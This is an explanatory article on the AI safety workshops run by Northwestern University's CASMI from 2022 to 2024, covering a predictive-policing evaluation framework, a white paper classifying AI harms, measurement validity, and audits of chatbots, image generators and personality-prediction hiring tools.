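# The AI safety workshops of Northwestern University's CASMI, 2022 to 2024

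## How the workshops began, and the first one, on policing (2022)

The Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI) is a research hub at Northwestern University, near Chicago, that studies the harm AI systems do to people and how their makers can prevent it. The computer scientist Kristian Hammond directs it. Between June 2022 and 2024 CASMI ran or co-ran at least five workshops on how to define, measure and anticipate such harm.

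CASMI opened on April 8, 2022. UL Research Institutes, a nonprofit safety research organization then called Underwriters Laboratories, funds the center and takes part through its Digital Safety Research Institute. It is separate from UL Solutions, the company that tests and certifies products. According to Campus Technology's *Research Hub to Explore Safety and Equity in AI* (2022), the nonprofit committed $7 million over three years and had worked with Northwestern on the effects of machine learning since 2020.

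At CASMI's launch, UL's chief executive, Terrence Brady, gave one reason for an organization with roots in product testing to fund meetings about algorithms. He said the internet and decision-making software are now so much a part of everyday life that a 128-year-old safety organization has to deal with them (Northwestern Engineering, *CASMI Celebrates Launch with Ribbon Cutting, Panel Discussion*). Another reason is probably that testers had no agreed standard to test such software against. A laboratory can test a toaster because everybody agrees on what a toaster must not do, such as start a fire, but there was no such agreement about software that ranks job applicants or sends police to a street corner. Hammond came close to saying this in *Measuring Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, CASMI's account of the July 2023 workshop. He said CASMI wants a set of best practices, but "in order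 to get there, we need to measure harm."

CASMI started with a framework for judging machine-learning systems, which are software that derives its rules from examples. According to CASMI's website, the framework separates fact-finding from judgment. An evaluator first establishes where the data came from and how they were processed, which algorithms the developers applied, and how people interact with the result. The evaluator then asks how the system affects the goals and values of the field that uses it. By July 2023, CASMI listed five parts: data, algorithms, interactions, deployment and evaluation. The policing workshop covered the first four, and the July 2023 meeting covered evaluation.

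Two terms come up throughout. A *sociotechnical* approach treats an AI system together with the people, institutions and assumptions around it. For a crime forecast, that means studying the officer who receives it and the resident who does or doesn't call the police, as well as the forecast's error rate. The *AI Incident Database* is a public collection of reported cases in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. CASMI's *AI Safety*, the report on the fifth workshop, explains that contributors share these failures so that others do not repeat them.

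The five workshops were:

- **June 2022:** "Best Practices in Data-Driven Policing," at Northwestern.
- **January 19 and 20, 2023:** "Toward a Safety Science of AI," which led to a white paper that year. Northwestern Engineering's *Defining Safety in Artificial Intelligence* covers the meeting.
- **July 18 and 19, 2023:** "Sociotechnical Approaches to Measurement and Validation for Safety in AI."
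- **October 16 and 17, 2023:** "Operationalizing the Measure Function of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework," in Washington, on voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. CASMI's partners, according to TRAILS's *Operationalizing the Measure Function of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), were the Federation of American Scientists and TRAILS itself, a research institute on trustworthy AI.
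- **2024:** a meeting with the Rockefeller Foundation on anticipating harm in medicine, journalism and law.

### The policing workshop and its framework

The June 2022 workshop was about software that forecasts where crime will happen, so that police departments can decide where to patrol. The best-known product was PredPol, later renamed Geolitica. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* describes how it worked. PredPol based its forecasts on the type, place and time of past crimes, since one crime tends to be followed by a spike of similar ones nearby. It marked the high-risk areas on an officer's beat as 500-by-500-foot boxes. Other systems also use features of the place, such as bars, bus stops or abandoned buildings.

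Two philosophers, Duncan Purves of the University of Florida and Ryan Jenkins of California Polytechnic State University, were then partway through a four-year project on the ethics of these tools. *A Machine Learning Evaluation Framework for Place-based Algorithmic Patrol Management* (Purves and Jenkins, 2023) set out their results in August 2023. "Place-based algorithmic patrol management" is their term for what most people call place-based predictive policing.

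The appendix to the framework lists sixteen participants in the two-day workshop. They include a senior vice president of ShotSpotter, which competes with Geolitica, and the head of AI at Axon, a police equipment maker. Captain Jonas Baughman of Kansas City was the only serving police officer. Mecole Jordan-McBride, a former community organizer in Chicago, came from New York University's Policing Project. The list also includes lawyers, philosophers, computer scientists and a data scientist from the RAND Corporation. Nobody on it came from Geolitica, although the company's product is one of the two the framework focuses on. CASMI counts the workshop as its first, but the framework credits Northwestern's Law and Technology Initiative with supporting it and elsewhere describes it as sponsored by the National Science Foundation, so the money seems to have come from several sources.

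Northwestern Engineering's *Ethical Framework Aims to Reduce Bias in Data-Driven Policing* credits the workshop with fine-tuning the framework, and participants' contributions appear in the text. Participants reported finding that race correlated with unexpected things, such as the location of railroad bridges. They also discussed the "ad hoc box," which an analyst draws on the map by hand to override the forecast. An analyst may have a good reason, such as a festival or word of a gang reprisal, but a department could also use the feature to keep a box permanently on one apartment building and harass the tenants. Purves and Jenkins suggest that vendors publicize such boxes, require extra signatures from higher up the chain of command, and watch for areas that collect too many of them.

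The workshop also discussed certification on the UL model, in which a manufacturer pays for safety testing and earns the right to put the UL mark on its product. Company representatives thought it too slow and too costly for machine learning, and one participant called it "frickin' expensive" with UL's own people in the room. Purves and Jenkins still think certification could work if communities press for it and there is a market for it.

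The finished framework has 63 voluntary recommendations for developers, police departments and community advocates. They are based on the stated view that the purpose of policing is to prevent crime and disorder while respecting constitutional rights and staying legitimate. Legitimacy here requires basic competence, proportionate means, equal enforcement and public trust.

The recommendations on data matter most. Police records mix crimes that residents report with crimes that officers come across on patrol. Officer-discovered crimes are often nuisance offenses such as vagrancy and vandalism, and records of them partly reflect where officers chose to patrol. Purves and Jenkins ask developers not to forecast such crimes, and they ask the makers of police record systems to label every entry by origin so that developers can filter them out. They acknowledge that leaving out officer-discovered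 crimes makes it harder to check a forecast, for example by seeing whether patrols find a crime about 20% of the time where the model gives a 20% chance of one.

A related recommendation is to forecast only crimes that cluster in particular places, that the sight of a patrol car can deter, and that matter to the people who live there. Domestic violence and fraud are unsuitable because a passing patrol does not deter them.

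For patrols, the framework relies on the "Koper curve," a finding from experiments at crime hot spots that the deterrent effect of police presence peaks after about 10 to 15 minutes. Further time adds little, so officers should move on after 15 minutes. The recommended locations should change at least daily. Departments could also have the software penalize places that officers have just visited, with the penalty shrinking with time and distance. Purves told Northwestern Engineering that the time limit is fairly easy to build in, since the software can stop giving officers credit for staying longer. It is harder to decide how often a patrol should return, and Purves and Jenkins concede that good data on this do not exist.

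For transparency, they want departments to tell residents how the software generates its patrol recommendations and to discuss the results of outside bias audits with them. Officers should also get reasons for the recommendations. An officer can act on "three burglaries here recently, at this time of day," but a warning of higher-than-average crime is useless and may put the officer on edge.

The framework calls for the companies to have a chief ethics officer with stated duties and internal ways to raise concerns in confidence, such as an anonymous tip line. Jenkins conceded that this costs more than a software change but argued that ethical conduct is often good business, though he gave no figures.

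### How patrols can feed on their own arrests

Critics of these systems most often point to a feedback loop in which patrols produce arrests, the arrests go into the data, and the data lead to more patrols. Purves and Jenkins argue that the loop can start without prejudiced officers, contrary to what many people assume, and a small example with invented numbers supports their argument.

Suppose people commit 600 offenses a month in neighborhood X and 400 in neighborhood Y. Officers behave identically in both, and an hour of patrol yields 0.6 arrests in X and 0.4 in Y because X has more crime to find. The department has 100 patrol hours a month and splits them evenly in the first month. After that, software divides each month's hours in proportion to the previous month's arrests.

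| Month (invented figures) | Patrol hours, X and Y | Arrests, X and Y | X's share of arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 and 50 | 30 and 20 | 60% |
| 2 | 60 and 40 | 36 and 16 | 69% |
| 3 | 69 and 31 | 42 and 12 | 77% |
| 4 | 77 and 23 | 46 and 9 | 84% |

The first month's data are accurate, with X having 60% of both the offenses and the arrests. From the second month on, X's lead counts twice, once because more crime happens there and again because more officers are there to see it. The ratio of arrests in X to arrests in Y grows by half every month, while the offenses stay at 600 in X and 400 in Y. Purves and Jenkins define bias as a tendency to predict crime in some places out of proportion to the actual rate. By that definition the model has become biased, although no officer treated anyone differently because of race. If most of the people in X are Black, they now bear most of the stops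 and mistaken arrests.

The example exaggerates the effect because it assumes that patrols deter nobody and that the software uses only the latest month's data. A model that pooled all past arrests would shift in the same direction more slowly, reaching 65% after the second month instead of 69%.

Calls from residents would break this loop. If people in both neighborhoods report half of all offenses, the software receives 300 calls from X and 200 from Y every month, and the split stays at 60 to 40 wherever the patrols go. But if distrust of the police means that residents of X report only a third of offenses, both neighborhoods produce 200 calls, and X gets too few patrols for its crime. Purves and Jenkins therefore recommend auditing every source of data, whoever generated it. They add that a rise in calls can mean more crime or more trust in the police, and that only regular surveys of residents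 can show which.

Using features of the place does not fully solve the problem either. A liquor store stays where it is for years, so a model that gives it much weight may keep sending officers to the same corner after crime there has fallen.

### Whether to keep the tools

Some cities decided it was best to stop using predictive policing. The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in the spring of 2020, Santa Cruz banned the practice that June, and Oakland followed in January 2021, as *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* recounts. Other scholars have called for a moratorium.

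The evidence that the tools reduce crime is also thin. *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a review from the R Street Institute, a think tank, mentions early successes such as Atlanta, where crime fell 8 and 9 percent in two pilot zones. The most favorable study, from 2015, had several authors with a financial stake in PredPol. RAND ran a randomized trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, and found no meaningful drop in property crime. Purves and Jenkins doubt that such a trial could pass an ethics board, since it amounts to an experiment on a community, but they cite the few that researchers have run. It is hard to see how a department can justify the burden on the people it patrols if it can't show a benefit.

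Jenkins answered that "the technology is not going away." Police departments will not throw out the data they have collected, he said, so the useful question is how to steer what they do with it. This is a fair prediction. When the Los Angeles police dropped PredPol, they were partway through a strategic plan for 2019 to 2021 that listed "enhancing data-driven policing" first among its activities for reducing crime. But it is a weak argument against a ban, because Santa Cruz and Oakland showed that a city can refuse a particular tool. The framework is more careful than Jenkins's remark. Its recommendations are compatible with a moratorium, and Purves and Jenkins say that using the tools at all may be wrong if departments and developers cannot meet those recommendations.

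The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argues that moving patrols to high-crime areas could raise total crime, even with better data. If people in poor, high-crime areas respond less to policing than people elsewhere, because they have fewer alternatives to crime, the added patrols could prevent less crime than their absence allows elsewhere. Harcourt would distribute patrols at random. Purves and Jenkins recommend only adding some randomness to the choice among high-risk places.

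By 2025 the term "predictive policing" had faded more than the practice. The National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) summarizes a workshop where the law professor Andrew Ferguson said that the term had fallen out of favor while "data-driven policing" remained popular. Jim Bueermann, another panelist, said that vendors were renaming and repositioning their tools and expected some form of them to become standard. Several speakers wanted a federal agency, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, to test such products before police use them. In 2023 the Atlas of Surveillance, a public database, listed 196 US agencies that used or had used predictive policing. Departments seldom announce that they use it, so any total for 2025 or 2026 would be a guess.

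No developer appears to have announced adopting the framework. In August 2023 Jenkins said that he and Purves were talking with a major developer, which he did not name, about testing some of the recommendations, but no result of those talks is public. Workshop materials from the National Academies cite the framework, and Ferguson argued at the National Academies for leaving police-discovered crimes out of the data, as Purves and Jenkins had. Adoption would be hard to detect anyway, because many departments kept to the 15-minute limit before the framework appeared, and some vendors had already refused to forecast loitering or drug possession.

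## Defining safety by types of harm: the January 2023 workshop and its white paper

In January 2023, seven weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, CASMI held a workshop called "Toward a Safety Science of AI" to discuss what it means to call any AI system safe. Its previous workshop, on policing, had dealt with one kind of software and a fairly well-known set of dangers. Hammond told Northwestern Engineering that the goal of the new workshop was "not to have one view on what safety is." He wanted participants to consider the range of harm that AI might do to individuals, groups and society.

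Safety engineers from other fields, AI researchers and lawyers attended. Their discussions followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people report what someone said at a meeting but not who said it. A few of the talks are on record with the speakers' names.

One speaker was Alwyn Goodloe, a computer scientist who works on safety-critical aerospace systems. According to CASMI's *Workshop to Explore Safety Measurement in Artificial Intelligence*, he said that machine learning lacks an "actionable specification," meaning requirements that engineers can use to design, build, test and maintain a system. Its specification is in effect a huge, opaque dataset. Developers of a face recognition system, for example, supply labeled photographs instead of writing down what makes two faces the same. Goodloe asked how he could assure a system "when I don't know what it's supposed to do." The systems he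 works on must never fail in their operating lifetime, and he questioned whether machine learning can be used in them until it meets that standard.

Kristian Lum of the University of Chicago, who had worked at a social media company, spoke about reducing inequality among a platform's users. Different notions of inequality can conflict. If a platform gives every post the same number of views, someone who posts ten times as often gets ten times as many views. Lum said people tend to treat ethical machine learning as a problem with the model, when "it's a whole system problem." She added that measurement is hard partly because people can't agree on the concept being measured.

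The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman gave the keynote, according to CASMI. Northwestern Engineering's *Developing Guardrails for Artificial Intelligence* also names Sean McGregor, who created the AI Incident Database, as a speaker.

### The three types of harm

*Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, the white paper by Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond that followed the workshop, starts by comparing AI with aircraft. An aircraft is safe if it reaches its destination, keeps its passengers unharmed and doesn't hurt the environment. The paper offers four possible definitions of a safe AI system: it causes no harm, it does more good than harm, it does less harm than whatever it replaces, or it has the potential to do so in the future. These definitions can conflict. A fleet of driverless cars that killed half as many people as human drivers would fail the first and meet the third. Almost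 any system would meet the fourth.

In the white paper, Einarsson and his co-authors propose to stop asking whether whole systems are safe and to work on specific types of harm instead. They list five steps: identify the harms, map them to the systems that tend to cause them, quantify them, remedy existing ones and prevent new ones. This makes the problem more manageable, but somebody still has to decide how much harm is too much. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* makes the need for that decision explicit by defining safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI."

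To identify harms, the workshop favored learning from safety workers in older fields and analyzing incidents that have already happened. Einarsson and colleagues then sort harms by who suffers them:

| Who is harmed | Usual cause | Examples in the white paper | Prospects for a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Bugs and oversights in development | Self-driving car crashes, a worker fired by mistake, navigation apps that sent drivers toward wildfires, wrong exam grades, unwanted pregnancies among users of a birth control app | Often easy to fix but hard to discover beforehand |
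| Groups | Biased data | Hiring tools that discriminate against women or disabled people, voice recognition trained mainly on white men, predictive policing | Detectable in the data beforehand but harder to fix later |
| Society | Systems that work as intended, at a scale where neglected minor harms or misuse add up | Online echo chambers, phone addiction, mass misinformation, job losses | Hardest to detect and prevent early |

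The white paper classifies some harms as harm to individuals even when they affect many people. One example is an accident in which a warehouse robot punctured a can of bear spray and sickened more than 50 people, because the victims had nothing in common except where they worked. Harm to society often starts as a small harm to one person. Workshop participants described this as "death by a thousand cuts," and their main example was young people who scroll for hours and become depressed because everyone else online looks happier.

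Some of these harms can have causes other than the ones in the table. Einarsson and his co-authors trace all their examples of individual harm to bugs or poor planning, but any method of birth control fails for some users even when it works as designed. They list predictive policing under biased data, but as the patrol example showed, a forecast can become biased even when it starts from accurate data. In that case, experts who inspected the original dataset, as the white paper recommends for this type of harm, would find nothing wrong with it.

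Relying on past incidents also favors harms that journalists notice. By March 2023 the AI Incident Database held more than 2,400 reports on over 400 incidents, according to CASMI, but these are much weaker evidence about harms that are slow or haven't happened yet. Northwestern Engineering illustrated the dangers of AI with a drug-discovery program that generated 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in under six hours. That case fits none of the three types, because researchers had reversed the program's goal on purpose and nobody got hurt. Extinction is also missing from the white paper's examples. This is consistent with Hammond's public position, since in June 2023 he called the idea that AI could wipe out humanity "shockingly overly dramatic."

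A wide definition of safety can include such risks. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a view close to the white paper's, in which every effort to prevent harm from AI counts as safety work, but it applies this view to the alignment of advanced systems as well as to bias and privacy. Safety engineers have also been moving toward a wider definition. According to *Risk of What* (2025), a draft from the University of York, their field spent decades on physical harm to people, property and the environment, and now needs a wider scope for AI.

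The mapping step is the least developed of the five. Einarsson and his co-authors give only one mapping there, which is that social media recommendation systems tend to create echo chambers. They hope that the AI community will eventually produce a list of likely harms for each kind of system that new developers can consult. The AI Incident Database has since gained more detailed labels. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes one scheme that separates tangible harms from intangible ones and past harms from possible future ones. Editors had applied it to 214 incidents.

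### Severity and scale

The three categories don't show which problems to fix first, since a system that wrongly fires people belongs in the same category as one that kills them. Einarsson and his co-authors therefore want to quantify harm, probably by combining its severity with the scale of the system. They sketch a diagram with those two axes but give no formula. The simplest reading is that total harm equals the number of people harmed multiplied by the severity of the harm to each. The figures below are invented.

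| System (invented figures) | Users a year | Share harmed | People harmed | Severity points each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis | 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 10 | 1,000 (serious injury) | 10,000 |
| Photo-sharing feed | 10,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 0.1 (a bad evening over body image) | 10,000 |

The feed does as much total harm as the taxis, although no single user suffers much. This is the point of the white paper's diagram. It also shows why a constant accident rate isn't good enough for a growing company. If the taxis carry ten times as many passengers at the same rate, they injure 100 people and total harm rises to 100,000. To keep total harm at 10,000, the company would have to cut the rate to 1 in 50,000.

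But the result depends almost entirely on the severity points. In the table, one serious injury equals 10,000 bad evenings. If a bad evening is scored at 0.01, the feed is a tenth as harmful as the taxis, and if it is scored at 1, the feed is ten times as harmful. Einarsson and his co-authors leave such choices to the "broader AI Safety community" and don't suggest how it could reach agreement. Without a common unit for injuries, lost jobs and misinformation, the diagram can do little more than rank systems that cause the same kind of harm.

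Multiplication also loses two things the three types were supposed to capture. The total is the same whether the 100,000 unhappy users are a random sample or nearly all teenage girls, so it can't show whether the harm falls on a particular group. And some harm to society doesn't grow in proportion to the number of users. A chatbot may not change an election by misleading a thousand voters, but if it misleads enough of them to swing the result, it affects everybody in the country, including people who have never used it.

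### Audits on the UL model

Einarsson and his co-authors call their last two steps "largely speculative," because the AI community has almost no way to make the owner of a harmful system change it. Participants repeatedly proposed safety audits, again modeled on the UL mark, which people look for on appliances even though UL can't stop anyone from selling a dangerous one. A developer whose AI system passed a rigorous audit could likewise show that the system was free from known harms. Participants also brought up legislation and liability as ways to persuade developers.

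The white paper also claims that an audited system could be used "without having to worry about any potential liability." This is wrong, or at least premature. An audit for known harms can't rule out new ones, and the white paper concedes that preventing every new harm to individuals may be impossible. A safety mark can help a manufacturer defend itself in court, but it doesn't generally prevent a lawsuit. Tech Policy Press' *First Do No Harm* proposes changing the law to create a "safe harbor" for developers who can prove that they followed the best practices of the time, but this would protect them only against claims over harm they could not have anticipated.

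AI systems are also harder to certify than toasters, which stay the same after they leave the factory. Developers keep updating AI software, and customers find new uses for it. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) argues for similar reasons that static standards can't deal with the risks of AI, and that different types of model need different audit methods.

To prevent harm, the white paper recommends auditing systems for potential harms before release, since people outside a development team currently have little influence on what it builds. It also says that nobody can prevent harm in new systems until existing ones have been fixed. This doesn't follow, because the paper also advises having experts inspect a dataset for bias before anyone trains a model on it, and a developer can do this today without waiting for older systems to be fixed.

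Einarsson and his co-authors agree that laws will probably be necessary, but think legislators won't get the balance right until a safety community can tell them which harms to target. Their survey of regulation in spring 2023 somewhat supports this view. Critics had called the European Union's draft AI Act vague, and US federal policy consisted mostly of voluntary guidance. The European Union adopted its act in 2024, before such a community had formed.

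UL Research Institutes paid for both the workshop and the white paper, which discloses the funding and says its findings may not represent the funder's views. Still, the white paper recommends the funder's historical approach and doesn't discuss the objection from the policing workshop that certification is too slow and too expensive for machine learning. The people involved overlap too. According to the AI Incident Database, McGregor helped start UL's Digital Safety Research Institute, and Hammond has contributed to the database. None of this makes audits a bad idea, but a more independent paper might have compared them with the alternatives. Shneiderman, the keynote speaker, mentioned several in an opinion piece for Maryland Today, including a National Algorithms Safety Board, audits by the big accounting firms and guidance from insurers.

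The white paper also says that it gives the attendees' consensus unless otherwise stated. Readers can't check this because the paper doesn't list the attendees or explain how anyone established that they agreed. Its wording suggests that some ideas had more support than others. It reports a "consensus" on how to identify harms and says that participants agreed on the importance of scale, but it calls audits a "recurring proposal" and introduces the three types of harm with "we suggest." It seems safest to treat the types as the authors' own and the audits as a popular idea. The paper omits Goodloe's question about specifications, perhaps the hardest one asked at the workshop.

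### Cataloging harms or proving safety

Goodloe's question was central to another workshop two years later. The National Science Foundation (NSF) had been funding research on safety in autonomous systems that learn, and in February 2025 the computer scientist Rajeev Alur brought some of those researchers together with others at the University of Pennsylvania. Their report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), covers several kinds of assurance, each with serious limits:

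- **Worst-case guarantees** come from formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system has some property for every input in a given range. Researchers have done this for small neural networks that keep drones from colliding with other aircraft. It is difficult for large models, and the proof depends on assumptions about the environment.
- **Probabilistic guarantees** state that a property holds with a certain probability. They are more practical for complex systems but can miss rare events, and they may fail when real inputs differ from the assumed ones.
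- **Runtime monitoring** checks a system while it operates. The monitor often has no correct answer to compare the output with.

A catalog of past incidents covers a harm only after it has happened to someone, whereas a proof can exclude failures that nobody has ever seen. But a proof requires a property that someone can state formally. Researchers can do this for "the drone does not hit the ceiling" but not, so far, for "the feed does not radicalize its users." Proving that software works as intended would also not prevent most harm to society as the white paper describes it, because that harm comes from software working as intended. The NSF participants listed languages for writing context-dependent safety requirements among the open research problems, so Goodloe's question still had no general answer in 2025.

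*Science of Safe AI* agrees with CASMI's white paper that scale matters, and uses a similar example: one bad driver does less harm than a fleet of vehicles with the same fault. It is more cautious about adding harms up. It says safety is "not always a scalar," meaning that a single number can't always express it, and suggests working with partial orders. In a partial order, one system ranks as safer than another only if it is at least as good on every kind of harm and better on at least one. The invented taxis injure people and the invented feed makes them unhappy, so neither would rank above the other. This avoids inventing exchange rates between harms, but a regulator with money to fix only one of the two systems couldn't use the ordering to choose between them.

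### What came of the plans

The white paper ended with plans to add AI safety tracks to existing conferences and, in the long term, to start a new conference or journal. The first plan went ahead at IAAI-24, a conference on applications of AI. Northwestern Engineering's *CASMI Recognizes Research Focused on Preventing, Mitigating AI Harms* (2024) reports that the creators of the AI Incident Database worked with CASMI and the IAAI-24 organizers to update the conference's track on AI incidents and best practices. CASMI also sponsored a $1,000 best-paper prize, announced in Cambo's *Submit Your AI Incident Research to IAAI!* (2023).

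The track had four papers. According to AAAI's *IAAI-24 Schedule* (2024), they took up one session on February 23, 2024, in ten-minute slots, followed by a panel on safety culture. Eli Sherman presented a proposed standard for disclosing an AI system's risks before release, and Kathrin Grosse spoke about attacks on AI systems. Christina Walker presented a database of political deepfakes, for which she and two colleagues won CASMI's prize.

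The fourth paper bears directly on the audit proposal. In *AI Evaluation Authorities*, Chadda, McGregor and colleagues (2024) tried to turn a one-time audit into a lasting product test. The audit had examined models that identify the names of people, places and organizations in text. A failure at this task may explain why Facebook's automated moderation flagged Plymouth Hoe, an English landmark, as offensive, although only Facebook's owner could confirm that. Each of the team's earlier audits had taken several months, while people downloaded the audited models and their variants about 27 million times in one month. The researchers therefore automated the test so that anyone could run it on a new model. They kept the test data secret and released only overall results, because developers who can see the data may train their models to pass without fixing the underlying problem.

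Two of the four authors worked at UL's Digital Safety Research Institute, so this was about as close as anyone connected with the workshop came to building its UL-style test. But the test has no passing threshold, which a UL mark depends on. Chadda and colleagues write that for most such issues it is difficult to defend any threshold of "good enough," and they compare models with one another instead. A buyer can learn which of three models best handles names from different languages, but not whether any of them is safe to use.

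According to *Submit Your AI Incident Research to IAAI!* (Paeth, 2024), the incidents track returned in 2025, with UL's institute replacing CASMI as prize sponsor. The new journal or conference does not seem to have appeared. CASMI announced neither in its news through December 2024, and in June 2026 its events calendar listed no upcoming events.

Outside audits of AI have gained support since the workshop, though there is no sign that CASMI was the reason. *AI System Evaluations*, from the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA), recommended requiring audits for designated high-risk systems. But according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), there are still no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing the most advanced systems. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing whole AI systems, found that more than 66%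 of the audits were only concepts or proposals and that most had no independent outside auditor. Some certification of AI is already under way, but without enforceable standards it can't yet give buyers the assurance that the UL mark gives for electrical appliances.

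## Measuring harm: the workshops of July and October 2023

Participants in the January 2023 workshop repeatedly discussed how hard it is to measure harm, and the white paper that followed said researchers should quantify it but gave no method. In July 2023, 32 scholars from universities, companies and government met at a CASMI workshop to work on that problem. Abigail Jacobs, who studies information and complex systems at the University of Michigan, organized the workshop with CASMI. She called the harm done by AI "fundamentally a measurement problem," according to CASMI, and wanted people to ask what assumptions a system's makers had built into it.

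### From a concept to a number

Jacobs had developed her approach with Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research, and the two discussed it in a fireside chat at the workshop. Their 2019 paper, *Measurement and Fairness*, borrows it from psychology, education research and political science. Researchers in those fields often want to measure a *construct*, an abstract concept that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status. They have to infer it from things they can observe. *Measurement modeling* means writing down the assumptions that connect the construct to those observations and then testing them.

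One of their examples is software that US health systems use to pick patients for programs that offer extra help with complex illnesses. The programs are meant for the patients who will benefit most. Nobody can observe that benefit in advance, so the developers get from the concept to the data in three steps:

1. The patients who will benefit most are those with the greatest care needs.
2. The patients with the greatest care needs are those whose care will cost the most.
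3. Past costs show whose care will cost the most.

Only the third step is an ordinary prediction problem. The flaw is in the second step, which a developer who tests only predictions will never examine. The cost of a patient's care depends on both how ill the patient is and how much care the patient manages to get.

In an invented example, two patients each need $10,000 of care a year. One gets all of it. The other has poor access to doctors and gets 60%, which costs $6,000. If the program accepts everyone above $8,000, it takes the first patient and leaves out the second, who would have to need about $13,300 of care to qualify. The program would make this mistake even if its model predicted both bills exactly.

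More data wouldn't help either. Jacobs and Wallach use height as an example. If measurement errors are random, the average of many measurements gets close to the true height. But men exaggerate their height on dating websites more than women do, so averaging any number of profiles gives the wrong height difference between the sexes.

They propose two kinds of test. Reliability means that similar inputs give similar outputs. A New York teacher with 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model that inferred his effectiveness from his students' test results, which is hard to believe of any teacher. Validity means that the numbers measure what they are supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, and these four show what is wrong with using care costs:

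| Aspect of validity | Question | Answer for care costs |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the data cover the construct and nothing else? | No, costs also reflect access to care |
| Discriminant | Do the numbers track something they shouldn't? | Yes, race: only 18% of the patients one model selected were Black |
| Predictive | Do the numbers predict related facts that the model didn't use? | Poorly: Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health |
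| Consequential | What happens when people act on the numbers? | Gaps in health between Black and white patients get worse |

The findings on race come from Obermeyer and colleagues' study of one such model. The 18% doesn't prove much by itself, since it depends on what share of all the patients were Black. The comparison of patients with similar predicted costs is better evidence.

Measurement modeling can't settle what a concept such as fairness should mean. Reporters showed that COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a high score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Both statements were true, and researchers later proved that a tool like COMPAS can't be fair in both senses when the groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach regard this as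 a dispute about values that people had mistaken for one about mathematics. They also treat validity as a matter of degree, so their tests have no pass mark for a regulator to apply.

### Who judges the output

Remi Denton, a research scientist at Google, presented two studies in which people evaluated AI output that depicts them. Denton concluded that "positionality matters," meaning that people's identity and experience affect how they judge a system.

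The first study, *I wouldn't say offensive but* (Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues, 2023), used 19 online focus groups in which 56 people with disabilities tried out a chatbot. Each group started with three of six prompts, such as a request for a story about a person with disabilities completing a task, and then steered the conversation from there. The researchers had picked prompts that would produce detailed answers about disability without trying to provoke offensive ones.

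When a prompt didn't name a disability, the chatbot mentioned wheelchairs more than anything else. Many of its characters were sad, helpless or waiting for somebody to cure them. In one story, a man with no legs gets tired of being laughed at, becomes a comedian and earns enough to buy two new legs. In another, friends tell a man he can't play basketball because he uses a wheelchair. Participants pointed out that wheelchair basketball is a well-known sport.

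Participants rarely called the answers offensive or toxic, though. They suggested 33 other descriptions, including "dehumanizing" and "violation of autonomy." This is a problem for developers who screen chatbots with software that looks for toxic language. In one story, a little girl carries a man across the street because there is no ramp for his wheelchair. The story contains no insult, so a toxicity filter would probably let it through. Participants wanted to keep the toxicity labels and add others.

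The second study was about image generators. Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, recruited 15 people with knowledge of Pakistan, 13 with knowledge of India and 8 with knowledge of Bangladesh. The participants suggested subjects, and the researchers turned these into 120 prompts and ran each one through two of four image generators. In focus groups, participants then looked at four images for each of four or five prompts. They identified three kinds of failure:

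- **Not recognizing the subject.** The generators imitated Monet well but not famous South Asian painters. For "Heer Ranjha," a love story about a couple from rural Punjab, they showed a man dressed like a king and no woman.
- **Falling back on a dominant culture.** "A photo of a house of worship" produced American-looking churches, and a prompt about Bangladesh's Language Day produced Hindi text.
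- **Repeating clichés.** For people spending their day in Peshawar, one participant got "a dusty street with a few rickshaws" and none of the city's markets or old woodwork.

Only participants from an oppressed caste described in depth how the images demeaned Dalits, the lowest group in the caste hierarchy. Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants objected more strongly than Indian ones to images that made all of South Asia look Indian. Developers who collect labels from several people often treat disagreement as noise and go with the majority, which here could have erased the finding about caste. Jacobs and Wallach's tests don't help much with this problem, because the two researchers left out agreement between raters as less relevant to quantitative methods.

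The two studies are most useful for identifying which failures to measure, and neither shows how common these failures are. Gadiraju and colleagues tested only one chatbot and used their survey ratings to prompt reflection, not as data. Qadri and colleagues say their study is not a systematic evaluation. All 36 of their participants spoke English, and 17 were academic researchers.

### One applicant, two personalities

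Mona Sloane, a sociologist then at New York University, spoke about software that assesses job applicants. She had helped audit Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer an applicant's personality from a resume or LinkedIn profile. For *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) bought subscriptions to both products and recruited 94 graduate students, most of whom supplied both a resume and a LinkedIn profile.

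Both products let an employer compare one applicant's resume score with another's LinkedIn score. That makes sense only if the same person gets about the same score from either document. The auditors checked this with rank correlations, which equal 1 if two sets of scores put the applicants in the same order and are near 0 if the orders are unrelated. They required at least 0.90, a standard from psychological testing for decisions about individuals. The ranges below cover the different personality traits:

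| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Resume or LinkedIn profile | 0.23 to 0.53 | -0.31 to 0.30 |
| File format of the resume | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 or higher |
| Same resume, about a month later | Identical scores | 0.96 or higher |

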